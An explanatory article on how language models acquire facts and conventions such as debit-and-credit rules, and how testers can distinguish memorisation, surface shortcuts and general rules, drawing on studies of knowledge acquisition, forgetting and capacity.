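# How language models learn facts and conventions such as accounting rules, and how to test what they have learned

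## What it means for a model to have learned an accounting rule

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them accounting questions, such as which account to debit, what the remaining inventory cost, or whether a tax threshold applies. The models learned their answers from text, and developers programmed in almost none of them. A correct answer may come from a general rule, a memorized sentence, or a cue in the wording that usually accompanies the right answer. The difference matters when someone relies on a model for a transaction that no textbook contains.

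### Learning by predicting the next token

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The cuts don't always match units of meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, received the number 940 as one token and 941 as two, "9" and "41". They attribute much of the trouble models had with multi-digit arithmetic to this way of splitting numbers.

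For a given stretch of tokens, the network computes a score *u* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show that the error at each position, the loss, depends only on the probability of that one token:

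loss = −log p(next token)

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Accountants record an increase in an asset as a debit", and the input stops just before the last word. Early in training, the network might give "debit" a probability of 0.2 and "credit" 0.5, with the remainder spread over other tokens. The loss is then −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Gradient descent moves each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) a small step in the direction that would lower the loss. If p is a token's probability, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for any other, which gives −0.8 for "debit" and +0.5 for "credit". The step therefore tends to raise the score of "debit" and lower the score of "credit". Once repeated steps have raised the probability of "debit" to 0.8, the loss has fallen to −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

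The network uses the same weights to predict millions of other sentences, so a correction made on a sentence about assets can also improve or worsen its predictions about equipment or inventory.

The training loss measures only how well a network predicts the text, whether or not it uses accounting rules to do so. Suppose that after the phrase "record this as a", the training text continues with "debit" seven times in ten and "credit" three times in ten. A network that uses only the phrase does best by predicting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an average loss of 0.61 nats. To lower the loss further, it needs to use something earlier in the text that helps distinguish the two cases. The type of account and the direction of the change would work, but a word that appears mostly near debits would often work too.

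Two further stages usually follow this pretraining. In instruction tuning, developers apply the same loss to written instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they train the model towards answers that people marked as better. In both stages, developers adjust the model's weights using examples rather than entering a table of debits and credits.

### Two claims inside "learned statistically"

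A model learns nearly everything it knows from patterns in text, as described above. It does not follow that the trained model contains only associations between words, though that may be true for a given topic. People often combine these two claims when they say that a model has learned accounting "only statistically".

Concluding that a model lacks some capacity because it can be described as a next-token predictor is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. A critic would need evidence that a next-token predictor cannot have the capacity in question. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that describing a trained model by its training objective leaves out much of what it does. We also can't infer from a model's size or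 training data that it has learned a rule for debits. Millière and Buckner conclude that resolving such disputes depends on experiments with trained models.

Some of those experiments are evidence against the pure-association view. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to five models without giving any example outputs. They chose rules that made the correct output unlikely by the standards of ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per model and rule, and for every rule at least one model clearly followed the description. Superficial word statistics cannot easily explain this result. However, the rules were in the prompt, so the experiment shows that models can follow a rule they are given, but not what their weights encode about debits and credits.

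German articles provide evidence on the other side, and the comparison is fair because they are also a human convention. German has six singular forms of "the" for twelve combinations of gender and case, so *der* serves both masculine subjects and feminine indirect objects. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) worked out which changes to a model's weights would swap one article for another in a single combination. Those changes frequently altered the articles in unrelated combinations too, and the most affected parts of the network overlapped heavily. A model that looked up gender and case separately should have kept the combinations separate. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. Their models had between 109 million and 3.2 billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the finding is more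 a warning that fluent grammar can hide memorisation than evidence about current systems.

### Enough bookkeeping to follow the tests

Accountants sort what they record into five types of account. The definitions below condense those in Australia's version of the international conceptual framework, AASB's *The elements of financial statements*. The last two columns follow a Penn State textbook chapter, *Rules of Debit (DR) and Credit (CR)*. A debit is an amount on the left side of an account and a credit is an amount on the right, and neither word means good or bad.

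| Account type | What it covers | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | A resource the business controls | Increases | Decreases |
| Liability | An obligation to hand over a resource | Decreases | Increases |
| Equity | What remains for the owners after liabilities | Decreases | Increases |
| Income | Gains that raise equity, apart from owners' contributions | Decreases | Increases |
| Expense | Costs that lower equity, apart from payouts to owners | Increases | Decreases |

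Double-entry bookkeeping is based on the equation assets = liabilities + equity. *On Double-Entry Bookkeeping* (Ellerman, 2014) illustrates it with three transactions by a company that starts with assets of 15,000, liabilities of 10,000 and equity of 5,000. For simplicity, the example records gains and costs directly in equity; a fuller set of books would first record them in income and expense accounts.

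| Event | Debit | Credit | Equation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses up materials | Equity 1,200 | Assets 1,200 | 13,800 = 10,000 + 3,800 |
| Makes and sells a product | Assets 1,500 | Equity 1,500 | 15,300 = 10,000 + 5,300 |
| Repays part of a loan | Liabilities 800 | Assets 800 | 14,500 = 9,200 + 5,300 |

Debits equal credits in every entry because the accounting equation has to stay true. A transaction can raise both sides of the equation, lower both sides, or move value within one side. When both sides rise, the increase in assets is a debit and the increase in liabilities or equity is a credit. When both sides fall, the decrease in assets is a credit and the decrease in liabilities or equity is a debit. When a company exchanges one asset for another, the asset it receives is a debit and the asset it gives up is a credit.

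An entry can balance and still be wrong. If a clerk records a new van as a repair expense, the debits equal the credits but the profit figure is false. *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models* (Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on writing entries in Beancount, a bookkeeping language whose software rejects any transaction that does not sum to zero. Of 300 sampled cases, 19 percent passed the software's checks, and more than half of those did not fit the event they were supposed to record. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of what current models can do, but balancing alone will never show that a model's entry is correct.

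### Facts, conventions and consequences

The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli published the double-entry system in 1494. In learning, that date counts as a fact, meaning a single item that a learner must pick up separately, because skill with ledgers wouldn't help anyone work it out.

Recording an increase in an asset as a debit is a convention, a rule that people agreed on, that covers endless cases, and that could have been different. Ellerman shows that bookkeepers could instead drop debits and credits and add positive or negative numbers to one-sided accounts. From the same starting equation and the same transactions, they would reach the same final equation. They could also put assets on the right and everything else on the left, and every ledger would be a mirror image that still balanced. Since nothing in the physical world determines which side an increase in an asset goes on, a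 model has to learn this from text.

Other statements follow from the conventions, such as the rule that total debits equal total credits. The rule that accountants debit expenses also follows, because credits increase equity, debits therefore decrease it, and an expense is by definition something that lowers equity. A student who understands this reasoning does not need to memorise the rule. Textbooks print it anyway, as a row in a table, and a model may well have stored that row without connecting it to the reasoning.

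*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes entailment, where a new statement must be true if the old ones are, from statistical generalisation, where it is probably true. The debit treatment of expenses is entailed. An account with "expense" in its name is only likely to be an expense, since a prepaid expense, such as rent paid in advance, is an asset. Mehri and Schütze also found that models can recall some facts well but fail to build new learning on them, so a model's ability to recite the table is weak evidence that it can build on the rows.

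Practical questions often combine facts, conventions and their consequences. In a tax that applies only above a threshold, the amount of the threshold is a fact, the decision to tax only the excess is a convention, and the tax due on a given income is a consequence of the two. A wrong answer might come from a mistake about any of the three.

### Three ways to the same right answer

A company pays 20,000 in cash for a delivery van. The correct entry debits Vehicles for 20,000 and credits Cash for the same amount, and a model gives that answer.

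The model may have remembered the exercise. Introductory courses often use the example of a company buying a van, and the training text may contain this exercise with its solution. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact reproduction of a token sequence seen before, which typically succeeds only when the wording changes little. A looser kind of memory could also explain the answer: the model may have stored "van purchase: debit Vehicles" and be able to produce it under several wordings.

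A model's correct answer may also rest on a surface pattern, a regularity in wording, position or frequency that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason it is right. Worked examples of purchases repeatedly put the item bought on the debit line and cash on the credit line. A model that links "bought" with a debit to the next noun, and "cash" with a credit, correctly records the purchase of a van for cash without representing what an asset is.

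The third possibility is that the model applies a general rule that an increase in an asset is a debit. The van is an asset and buying it increases that asset, so the model records a debit. Because the rule depends on the features that determine the correct entry, it also works for a purchase that never appeared in the training text.

The answer "debit Vehicles" doesn't help us choose among these three explanations, because all three predict it with near certainty. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. If the question had offered only a choice between debit and credit, a correct answer would favour each explanation over random guessing by only about two to one.

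The same problem arises outside bookkeeping. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about which of two countries is larger. When asked about China and Luxembourg, in that order, a model can answer correctly by comparing areas, by naming the country it has met more often in text, or by naming the one mentioned first. For France and Brazil, the last two methods both give France, which is wrong. Models in that study do reach the correct comparison when the training data suit it. A suspicious answer can also have more than one possible cause. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found that three leading models gave answers they could not have derived from the altered text. The paper does not establish whether the models had memorised the published solutions,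 completed a pattern familiar from widely used languages, or done some of each.

A model may well learn accounting partly as general rules and partly as memorised cases, because the rules have exceptions. Assets normally increase with debits, but accumulated depreciation, the running total of wear on equipment, is listed among the assets and increases with credits. A competent bookkeeper needs to know both the rule and the exception. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a mathematical model of this situation in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A fraction 1 − ε of the training examples gets labels from a fixed rule, and the remaining fraction ε gets random labels, which a learner can only memorise. The learner is never told which examples are which. It is then tested on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling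 the random labels it saw.

With enough spare capacity, one network can do well on both the rule and its exceptions. However, the setting that makes a simple learner best at the rule can also make it worse at recalling the exceptions, and the balance depends on the learner's design. Farné and colleagues analysed much simpler learners than language models, so their result shows that a mixture is possible, but not how much of each a given chatbot contains. It is still evidence against assuming that only one of the explanations can be right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves the term "principled understanding" for a model that stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact internal circuit connecting them. A model could have such a circuit for ordinary assets and still store accumulated depreciation as a special case.

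Different tests resolve different parts of the ambiguity. Asking directly shows that the answer is available, and recall (producing it unaided) demands more than recognition (confirming it when shown). Rewording the question shows whether the model depends on one remembered sentence. Changing the case from buying the van to selling it puts cash on the debit side, where the usual cue gives the wrong answer. A held-out case, which researchers kept out of the training text, rules out memory of the item itself. An altered-rule test states a different convention and checks whether the model applies it or falls back on the usual one. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can show that the network represents the account type, though the answer may not depend on that representation. Knowledge editing changes one stored fact so that researchers can check whether its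 consequences also change.

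## How facts in the training text become stored knowledge

A model can recall a fact unaided only if training has left a strong enough trace of it in the weights. Testers can estimate beforehand how likely that is, because researchers have measured how these traces build up, how they fade and how many fit in a network. Most of these researchers use invented facts because they can control exactly how often each one appears in the training text. Nobody can reliably count how often a web-sized training text states a real fact.

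### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented facts into the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The facts came from 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared once. Another third appeared ten times in identical wording, with 100 training steps between appearances, and the remaining third appeared ten times in ten different wordings. Between insertions, OLMo trained on its ordinary text.

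At each step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the final words of test sentences. This is the loss with its sign reversed. Some test sentences repeated a passage exactly, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

All three measures jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell while it trained on other text. The jump was largest for exact sentences and smallest for combinations. The next exposure produced another jump, starting from what remained of the previous one. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. However, versions of the same model already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally, so long pretraining doesn't seem to make a model learn a fact faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that long pretraining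 helps because the model is exposed to more facts, more times.

A simplified calculation shows why the spacing of exposures matters so much. Suppose each exposure adds 0.5 to the log probability of the right answer, and a fraction r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the gain just after each one settles at

0.5 / (1 − r)

Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.001. If 90 percent of the gain survives each interval between repetitions, the total gain in log-probability settles at 5, which multiplies the probability by e⁵, or about 148, and raises it to roughly 0.15. If only half survives, the total settles at 1 and the probability stops rising at about 0.003, even with a hundred more repetitions at the same spacing.

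### Forgetting and the frequency threshold

Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that remains falls in a nearly straight line when they plot it against the logarithm of the number of steps since its peak:

change in share retained ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For exact sentences from the repeated identical passages, the version of OLMo from the middle of training had an *a* of 0.25, so it lost about a quarter of the original gain between step 10 and step 100, and another quarter between step 100 and step 1,000. The paper calls this a power law. Forgetting slows over time, but the fitted line still reaches zero, in this case after roughly 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. If more text than that separates two statements of a fact, the gain from the first is gone before the model reaches the second. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold, and argue that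 a model never learns a fact that appears less often, however long pretraining lasts.

In a training text of 1.5 trillion tokens, an interval of 105 billion corresponds to about 14 evenly spaced statements of the fact. That would be the minimum for gains to start accumulating, and recall would take many more. The figure is uncertain because the researchers tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps after the insertions ended and extrapolated to 25,000. If forgetting levels off beyond the measured range, there is no sharp threshold. They also measured probabilities and did not check which answers the model would produce. Their data do support well the weaker claim that widely spaced exposures are much less effective than closely spaced ones, and that more training on the same mixture of text doesn't fix this.

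Duplicate text and batch size both affect how much a model gains from each exposure to a fact and how quickly it forgets. Identical copies of a passage produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two groups were at a similar level by the end of the measured period. This may partly explain why removing duplicate documents produces better models. Batch size is the number of text sequences the network processes before each update of its weights. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated point of complete forgetting fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of that drop occurs because the smaller batch means 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text, and each update can overwrite something the model has learned.

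More recent work has measured how accurately models answer questions, as well as the probabilities they assign. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks, then tested them with four-option questions. In a model with 360 million weights, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, climbing steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelling off by about 1,000. In English, it rose from 34 percent after one exposure to 96 percent after about 1,000. A logarithmic curve through those two points gives about 61 percent after 20 exposures and 75 percent after 100, so going from 1 exposure to 20 would add more accuracy than going from 100 to 1,000.

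Because the questions were multiple-choice, these scores measure recognition, and scores for recall would be lower. The counts also don't carry over directly to a large training run. The small model read about 7.2 billion tokens, so 1,000 exposures meant one every 7 million tokens. At that density, a training text of 1.5 trillion tokens would state the fact about 200,000 times.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that frequency matters for real facts too. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, they followed OLMo-7B through pretraining and found that its growing accuracy depended mainly on how often each fact appeared in the training text.

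### General patterns come before individual facts

Learning involves a delay that the averages above don't show. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major subject, an employer and a place of residence. They reserved some sentence templates for testing so that a network couldn't succeed by reproducing a training sentence. They also calculated the lowest loss a network could reach if it knew how common each university or birthplace was but nothing about any particular person.

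Learning went through three phases. The networks first learned what kinds of values occur and how often, which brought them to that calculated loss very quickly. The loss then stayed there, sometimes for thousands of steps, while accuracy on individual people remained near zero. The networks began to connect names with the right values only after this plateau. The plateau lasted about 0.43 × N^0.81 steps for N people, or roughly 750 steps for 10,000 people and 4,800 for 100,000.

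Performance did not improve during the plateau, but the networks were learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a fact such as their university. To test whether the need to learn this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a network that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Until the name influences the prediction, training on errors about the university mostly changes the wrong parts of the network.

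The plateau was shorter when a few people appeared very often in the training text, probably because the attention patterns learned from these people also work for the rare ones. However, the networks then learned facts about the rare people more slowly. Real text also mentions a few people very often. These networks had only 44 million weights outside their token tables. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that training on ordinary text has similar plateaus for particular tasks.

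When the networks began to recall the people in their training text, they also began to give specific, wrong values for people they had never encountered. Their loss on these unfamiliar people rose above what they would have achieved by relying only on how often each value occurred overall. The networks were less confident on average about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, but this average difference can't be used to identify individual false answers.

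A model might similarly learn early that new accounting standards usually take effect on 1 January, and only much later learn the year each one takes effect. A date that fits this pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the standard. Questions about a standard that doesn't exist are a useful control, because any specific date the model gives must be invented.

### Varied wording makes a fact easier to retrieve

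A model can store a sentence and still fail to give the fact in it when asked in a different way. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), a series of experiments on invented biographies, found that models could use stored facts flexibly if the training text had presented them in enough different ways. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect by training a network on either one biography per person or five with different wording, then testing it on biographies worded in new ways.

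The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. The first two columns show how often it got the first token of the answer right, and the last shows how often it got the whole answer right.

| Biographies per person | First token, training wording | First token, new wording | Whole answer, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 14% | 3% |
| Five | 96% | 95% | 83% |

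The network trained on one biography per person did about as well as the other network on its training text, but worse on new wording. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model of a one-layer network, in which attention goes to the tokens that narrow down the answer most. If a person has only one biography, the phrases around the name can also point to the answer. With five biographies, the same phrases appear with many different answers, so the network relies more on the name. When the researchers varied the number of biographies at random around an average of five, results on new wording were almost as good, so not every fact needs the same amount of variety.

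This fits what Chang and colleagues saw in a real pretraining run, where the advantage of exact sentences over reworded ones almost disappeared when the inserted passages were paraphrased. For a tester, this means that fifty copies of one paragraph on fifty websites count for less than fifty differently worded passages would.

Translation is an extreme change of wording, and small models transfer little factual knowledge across it. Gaber and colleagues calculated that, between English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language added only 0.9 percent as much to accuracy as one in the same language for a model with 360 million weights, and 5.9 percent as much for one with 7 billion. Much of the problem is that the languages use different tokens. When the researchers trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of token numbers, no facts transferred between the copies,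 although grammar and meaning were identical. Liu and colleagues did find that some rare facts in other languages benefited from their English counterparts, mostly where named entities were involved. Transfer may well be better in today's much larger systems, but if a tax rule appears mainly in Japanese sources, a fair test of stored knowledge should include a question in Japanese.

### How much a model can hold

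Storage capacity sets another limit. Researchers measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing one of *n* equally likely values takes log₂ *n* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth dates from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so each date carries

log₂(12 × 28 × 200) = log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16.0 bits

The birth city (one of 200), university (300), major (100) and employer (263) add about 30.6 bits, for a total of 46.6 bits per person. The working city adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

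Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of many sizes on such biographies and measured how much information each stored per weight. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per weight, a network with 7 billion weights could hold about 14 billion bits, enough for the details of about 300 million of these invented people, ignoring the information in their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight.

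The same arithmetic suggests that accounting facts need very little space. If the year in which a standard took effect could be any of 64 years, storing it takes 6 bits. Ten thousand such dates would take 60,000 bits, which at 2 bits per weight is the equivalent of 30,000 weights out of 7 billion. This is an average, because a network spreads facts over many shared weights rather than storing each date in three particular ones. Accounting facts alone therefore need too little space to explain why a model is missing one of those dates.

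Competition with other text is a better explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk text, at seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge in the network by a factor of 20 when each useful fact had 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each had 1,000. Placing a special marker before every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A website's name at the start of each document could have the same effect, which would favour facts from recognisable sites such as a standard-setter's.

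Li tested capacity in released models with 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, that a model could not answer by applying a rule. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Li's explanation is that each model has a rough frequency cutoff below which it fails to recall facts, and that larger models have lower cutoffs. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. A compact model may therefore handle a difficult consolidation well but fail to recall when a minor amendment took effect.

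Li also tested several generations of models on one obscure subject, a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from a single year. By April 2026, three leading models could name challenges from several years. Models usually recall that something exists more easily than they recall its details, and a model that correctly describes the purpose of an accounting standard may still invent its paragraphs.

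### Adding facts after pretraining

Developers often update a model by continued pretraining, or further next-token training on new documents. An accounting firm might do this with the latest standards. It would probably watch the loss to see whether the training was working, but the evidence suggests that the loss can be misleading.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models on recent versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. After each epoch (one complete pass through the pages), they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned the new information was how often the person or place appeared in the original pretraining data. The models learned facts about the frequent ones, often forgot them and sometimes relearned them, but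 learned little about the rare ones. Even the rare ones appeared in at least 1,000 documents.

In a longer run, the researchers gave the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, 100 passes over the 100 main pages. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell quickly and then levelled off. Recall peaked at 37 to 38 percent between the third and fifth passes, then fell to between 20 and 23 percent. Choosing the version with the lowest loss would have meant choosing one that had already lost much of what it had learned.

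Loss can fall while recall gets worse, because loss is an average over every token. On a page of 2,000 tokens, ten might state the facts that someone will later ask about. If the loss on each of those ten rises by 1 and the loss on each of the other 1,990 falls by 0.01, the total loss still falls by 9.9. The questions are also worded differently from the page, so a model can get better at reproducing the page without getting better at answering them.

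This collapse may not generalise far. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and applied it only to parts of the attention mechanism. Training all the model's weights might store facts better. The model's accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell from 50 percent to below 30, so it may have lost some of its general ability to answer questions as well as the facts.

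Other experiments confirm that learning new facts can damage recall of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their networks on biographies of new people, recall of the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the networks had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training, called replay, reduced this loss. Wang and colleagues likewise found that replaying even a small share of old text greatly reduced forgetting. Their analysis suggests that penalties for changing the weights only change how fast networks forget.

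Concepts may interfere with each other most during training when they are similar. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, gave models invented names for real concepts and trained them on each concept together with 100 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the right answer was 0.78 when the others were closely related and 0.89 when they were only weakly related. International and American accounting standards often treat the same transaction in similar but not identical ways, so they seem likely to interfere with each other, although the study did not test them. Yao and colleagues also report that models forget strongly learned concepts more, but this finding is weakened by the use of the score after learning to calculate both learning and forgetting, which pushes the two to rise together.

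Mousavi and colleagues found that giving the model the document with the question worked better than any training method they tried. For rare entities, the best training raised the recall of Llama 3.1 8B by 3 percentage points, while giving it the right page raised recall by 26. A firm that needs the current text of a standard should give the model that text. A tester who wants to measure stored knowledge has to switch off search and document access.

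### What to expect of accounting facts

None of these studies counted how often training texts state particular accounting rules, so the claims below are inferred from results on spices, Wikipedia pages and invented biographies. They are based on how often a statement is likely to appear, how much its wording varies, and how many similar statements compete with it.

| Item | Likely presence in training text | Expected stored knowledge |
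|---|---|---|
| An increase in an asset is a debit | Very frequent, in many wordings and languages | Firm recall under most wordings |
| The year a major standard took effect | Frequent, in guides, company reports and news | Usually correct, more reliably in larger models |
| A tax threshold for one particular year | Frequent for a while, next to other years' amounts | The right kind of amount, possibly from another year |
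| A rare transitional paragraph | A few documents, many of them near-copies | The topic is familiar, but details are weak or invented |

A transitional paragraph sets out how a company should move from an old accounting standard to a new one, including whether it must recalculate earlier years. It applies for a short time, and few people write about it in their own words. The basic debit rule, by contrast, appears in every introductory textbook, in exercises, in video transcripts and in answers to students' questions. If exposure has the same effect for accounting rules as for invented facts, a model should learn the debit rule well and most transitional paragraphs poorly. Some transitional rules will be exceptions, because thousands of companies had to explain in their annual reports how they applied them.

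Testers can roughly predict whether a model has learned a specific point by searching for independent explanations of it. Counting mentions of the standard isn't enough. Gaber and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated exposure this way, because a document can mention a subject without stating the fact in question. For example, thousands of pages may mention a lease standard while only a few explain one of its transitional options. If a model's training data is public, as OLMo's is, testers can search it directly. For most commercial models, they have to rely on what is available on the web and in books.

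## When repeated examples become a general rule

A model can also learn a general rule that is never stated in its training text, because one procedure that covers many examples can lower the loss while using less of the model's capacity than storing every example.

### Why a rule can cost less than its examples

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, measured this saving in bits. They invented a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each category. Categories A to E always appear in that order, and the word from the sixth category, U, goes either at the beginning or at the end. A model that knows nothing about the language gives all 60 words an equal chance at every position, so its loss on a sentence, in bits, is

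6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44

A model that knows the categories and their order chooses among only ten words at each position, and between two places for U:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93

Knowing the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits on every sentence. The researchers trained their models on half of the 100,000 possible A-to-E strings. Also memorizing which half would save only one more bit per sentence, but would take about 100,000 bits to store, one for each possible string. Storing the category of each word takes only 60 × log₂ 6, or about 155 bits.

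The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which learned in the order that the figures suggest. Early in training, the losses on familiar and new strings fell together towards 20.93 bits. The smallest model stayed near that level, but the largest went on to memorise the training strings, and its predictions for new ones got worse. By then it had gone through the same million sentences about 128 times. A network with spare capacity can therefore learn a rule and later lose part of it.

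Other networks have learned in the opposite order. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a network that Power and colleagues trained in 2022 on a modular addition table, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum, like hours on a clock. The network seemed to memorise its examples first and only later replaced them with a compact circuit. One possible reason for the difference is that knowing the category of even one word improves predictions for many sentences, while a half-formed addition circuit may produce few correct sums.

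Learning a general rule for debits and credits saves less storage than it might seem. Suppose textbooks use 200 accounts, each of which can rise or fall. Storing the correct side for all 400 combinations takes 400 bits. Storing only the side on which each account increases, plus the rule that decreases go on the other side, takes just over 200 bits. But storing each account's type, one of five, takes 200 × log₂ 5, or about 464 bits, which is more than memorising every answer.

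Journal entries alone would therefore do little to make a network represent account types. The types are worth storing because they also help to predict other text, such as whether an item appears on the balance sheet or the income statement. A network that has already learned the types needs only five more bits to store the debit rule, one for each type.

Gradient descent updates the model using only the current loss, without comparing these totals, so a cue that quickly lowers the loss can dominate for a long time.

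### Shortcuts often come first

Chan and colleagues tracked how shortcuts and a correct method competed during training. They trained models with 163 million weights for two passes over about a billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. Models of this size don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so they added sentences that named two countries and stated which had the larger area. These sentences made up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent of the total.

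Every 200 steps, the researchers tested the model on pairs of countries, with each pair in both orders. They then fitted a formula to predict which country the model would choose:

p(first country) = σ(w₁ log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ log(a₁/a₂) + b)

Here *n* is the number of times each country has appeared in training so far, *a* is its area, and σ turns the total into a probability. Because each pair appears in both orders, *b* measures any preference for the country in a particular position. The researchers removed each part of the formula in turn and measured how much worse it predicted the model's choices.

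With all four mixtures, the models at first favoured the country that appeared more often in their training data. This is a reasonable guess, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The tendency peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000. After that, the results depended on the share of comparison sentences.

| Share of comparison sentences | Tokens per pass | What followed the frequency phase |
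|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Choice by position, until the end of training |
| 0.01% | About 100,000 | Choice by position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | About 1 million | Choice by position, then correct comparison from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | About 10 million | Correct comparison within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

The threshold for learning the correct method lies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. At roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 0.01 percent amounts to about 5,000 comparisons per pass, while there are 23,220 possible pairs of countries. The added sentences also favoured the countries that ordinary text mentions most, so many small countries must have appeared in few comparisons or none. The models below the threshold may therefore have lacked facts about the countries as well as a method for comparing them.

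Chan and colleagues suggest that in each phase the model uses the easiest cue that still lowers the loss. Using frequency requires only word counts, using position requires some knowledge of sentence structure, and comparing correctly requires facts about both countries. This explains the first and last phases better than the middle one, because choosing by position is right only half the time when every pair appears in both orders. The model may have picked up the habit from other text, where position helps predict the next word.

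To check whether the models had simply memorised the pairs, the researchers repeated the 1 percent experiment with a fifth of the pairs left out of the added sentences. The model learned to compare the omitted pairs about as well as the others, so it had not just memorised answers. It may still not have used areas, because the added sentences never stated any. A model could learn from the comparisons that Brazil is usually the larger country, rank the other countries in the same way, and compare ranks. That works for new pairs of familiar countries but not for a country that has never appeared in a comparison. Similarly, a model that had learned how often each account appears on the debit side could handle many new pairings of common accounts without representing what an asset is.

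The distribution of examples mattered as well as their number. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became weaker and the model started making correct comparisons sooner. This selection also changed the topics of the text, which may explain part of the effect. With ordinary text, the model still showed some preference for frequently mentioned countries late in training.

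More examples of a pattern don't always help a model extend it to new cases. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes five network designs trained on Spanish verbs, some of which follow an irregular stem pattern. When the share of these irregular verbs in training rose from 10 to 90 percent, accuracy on invented verbs fell in all five designs, and in the best two it fell from 48–49 percent to 37–42 percent.

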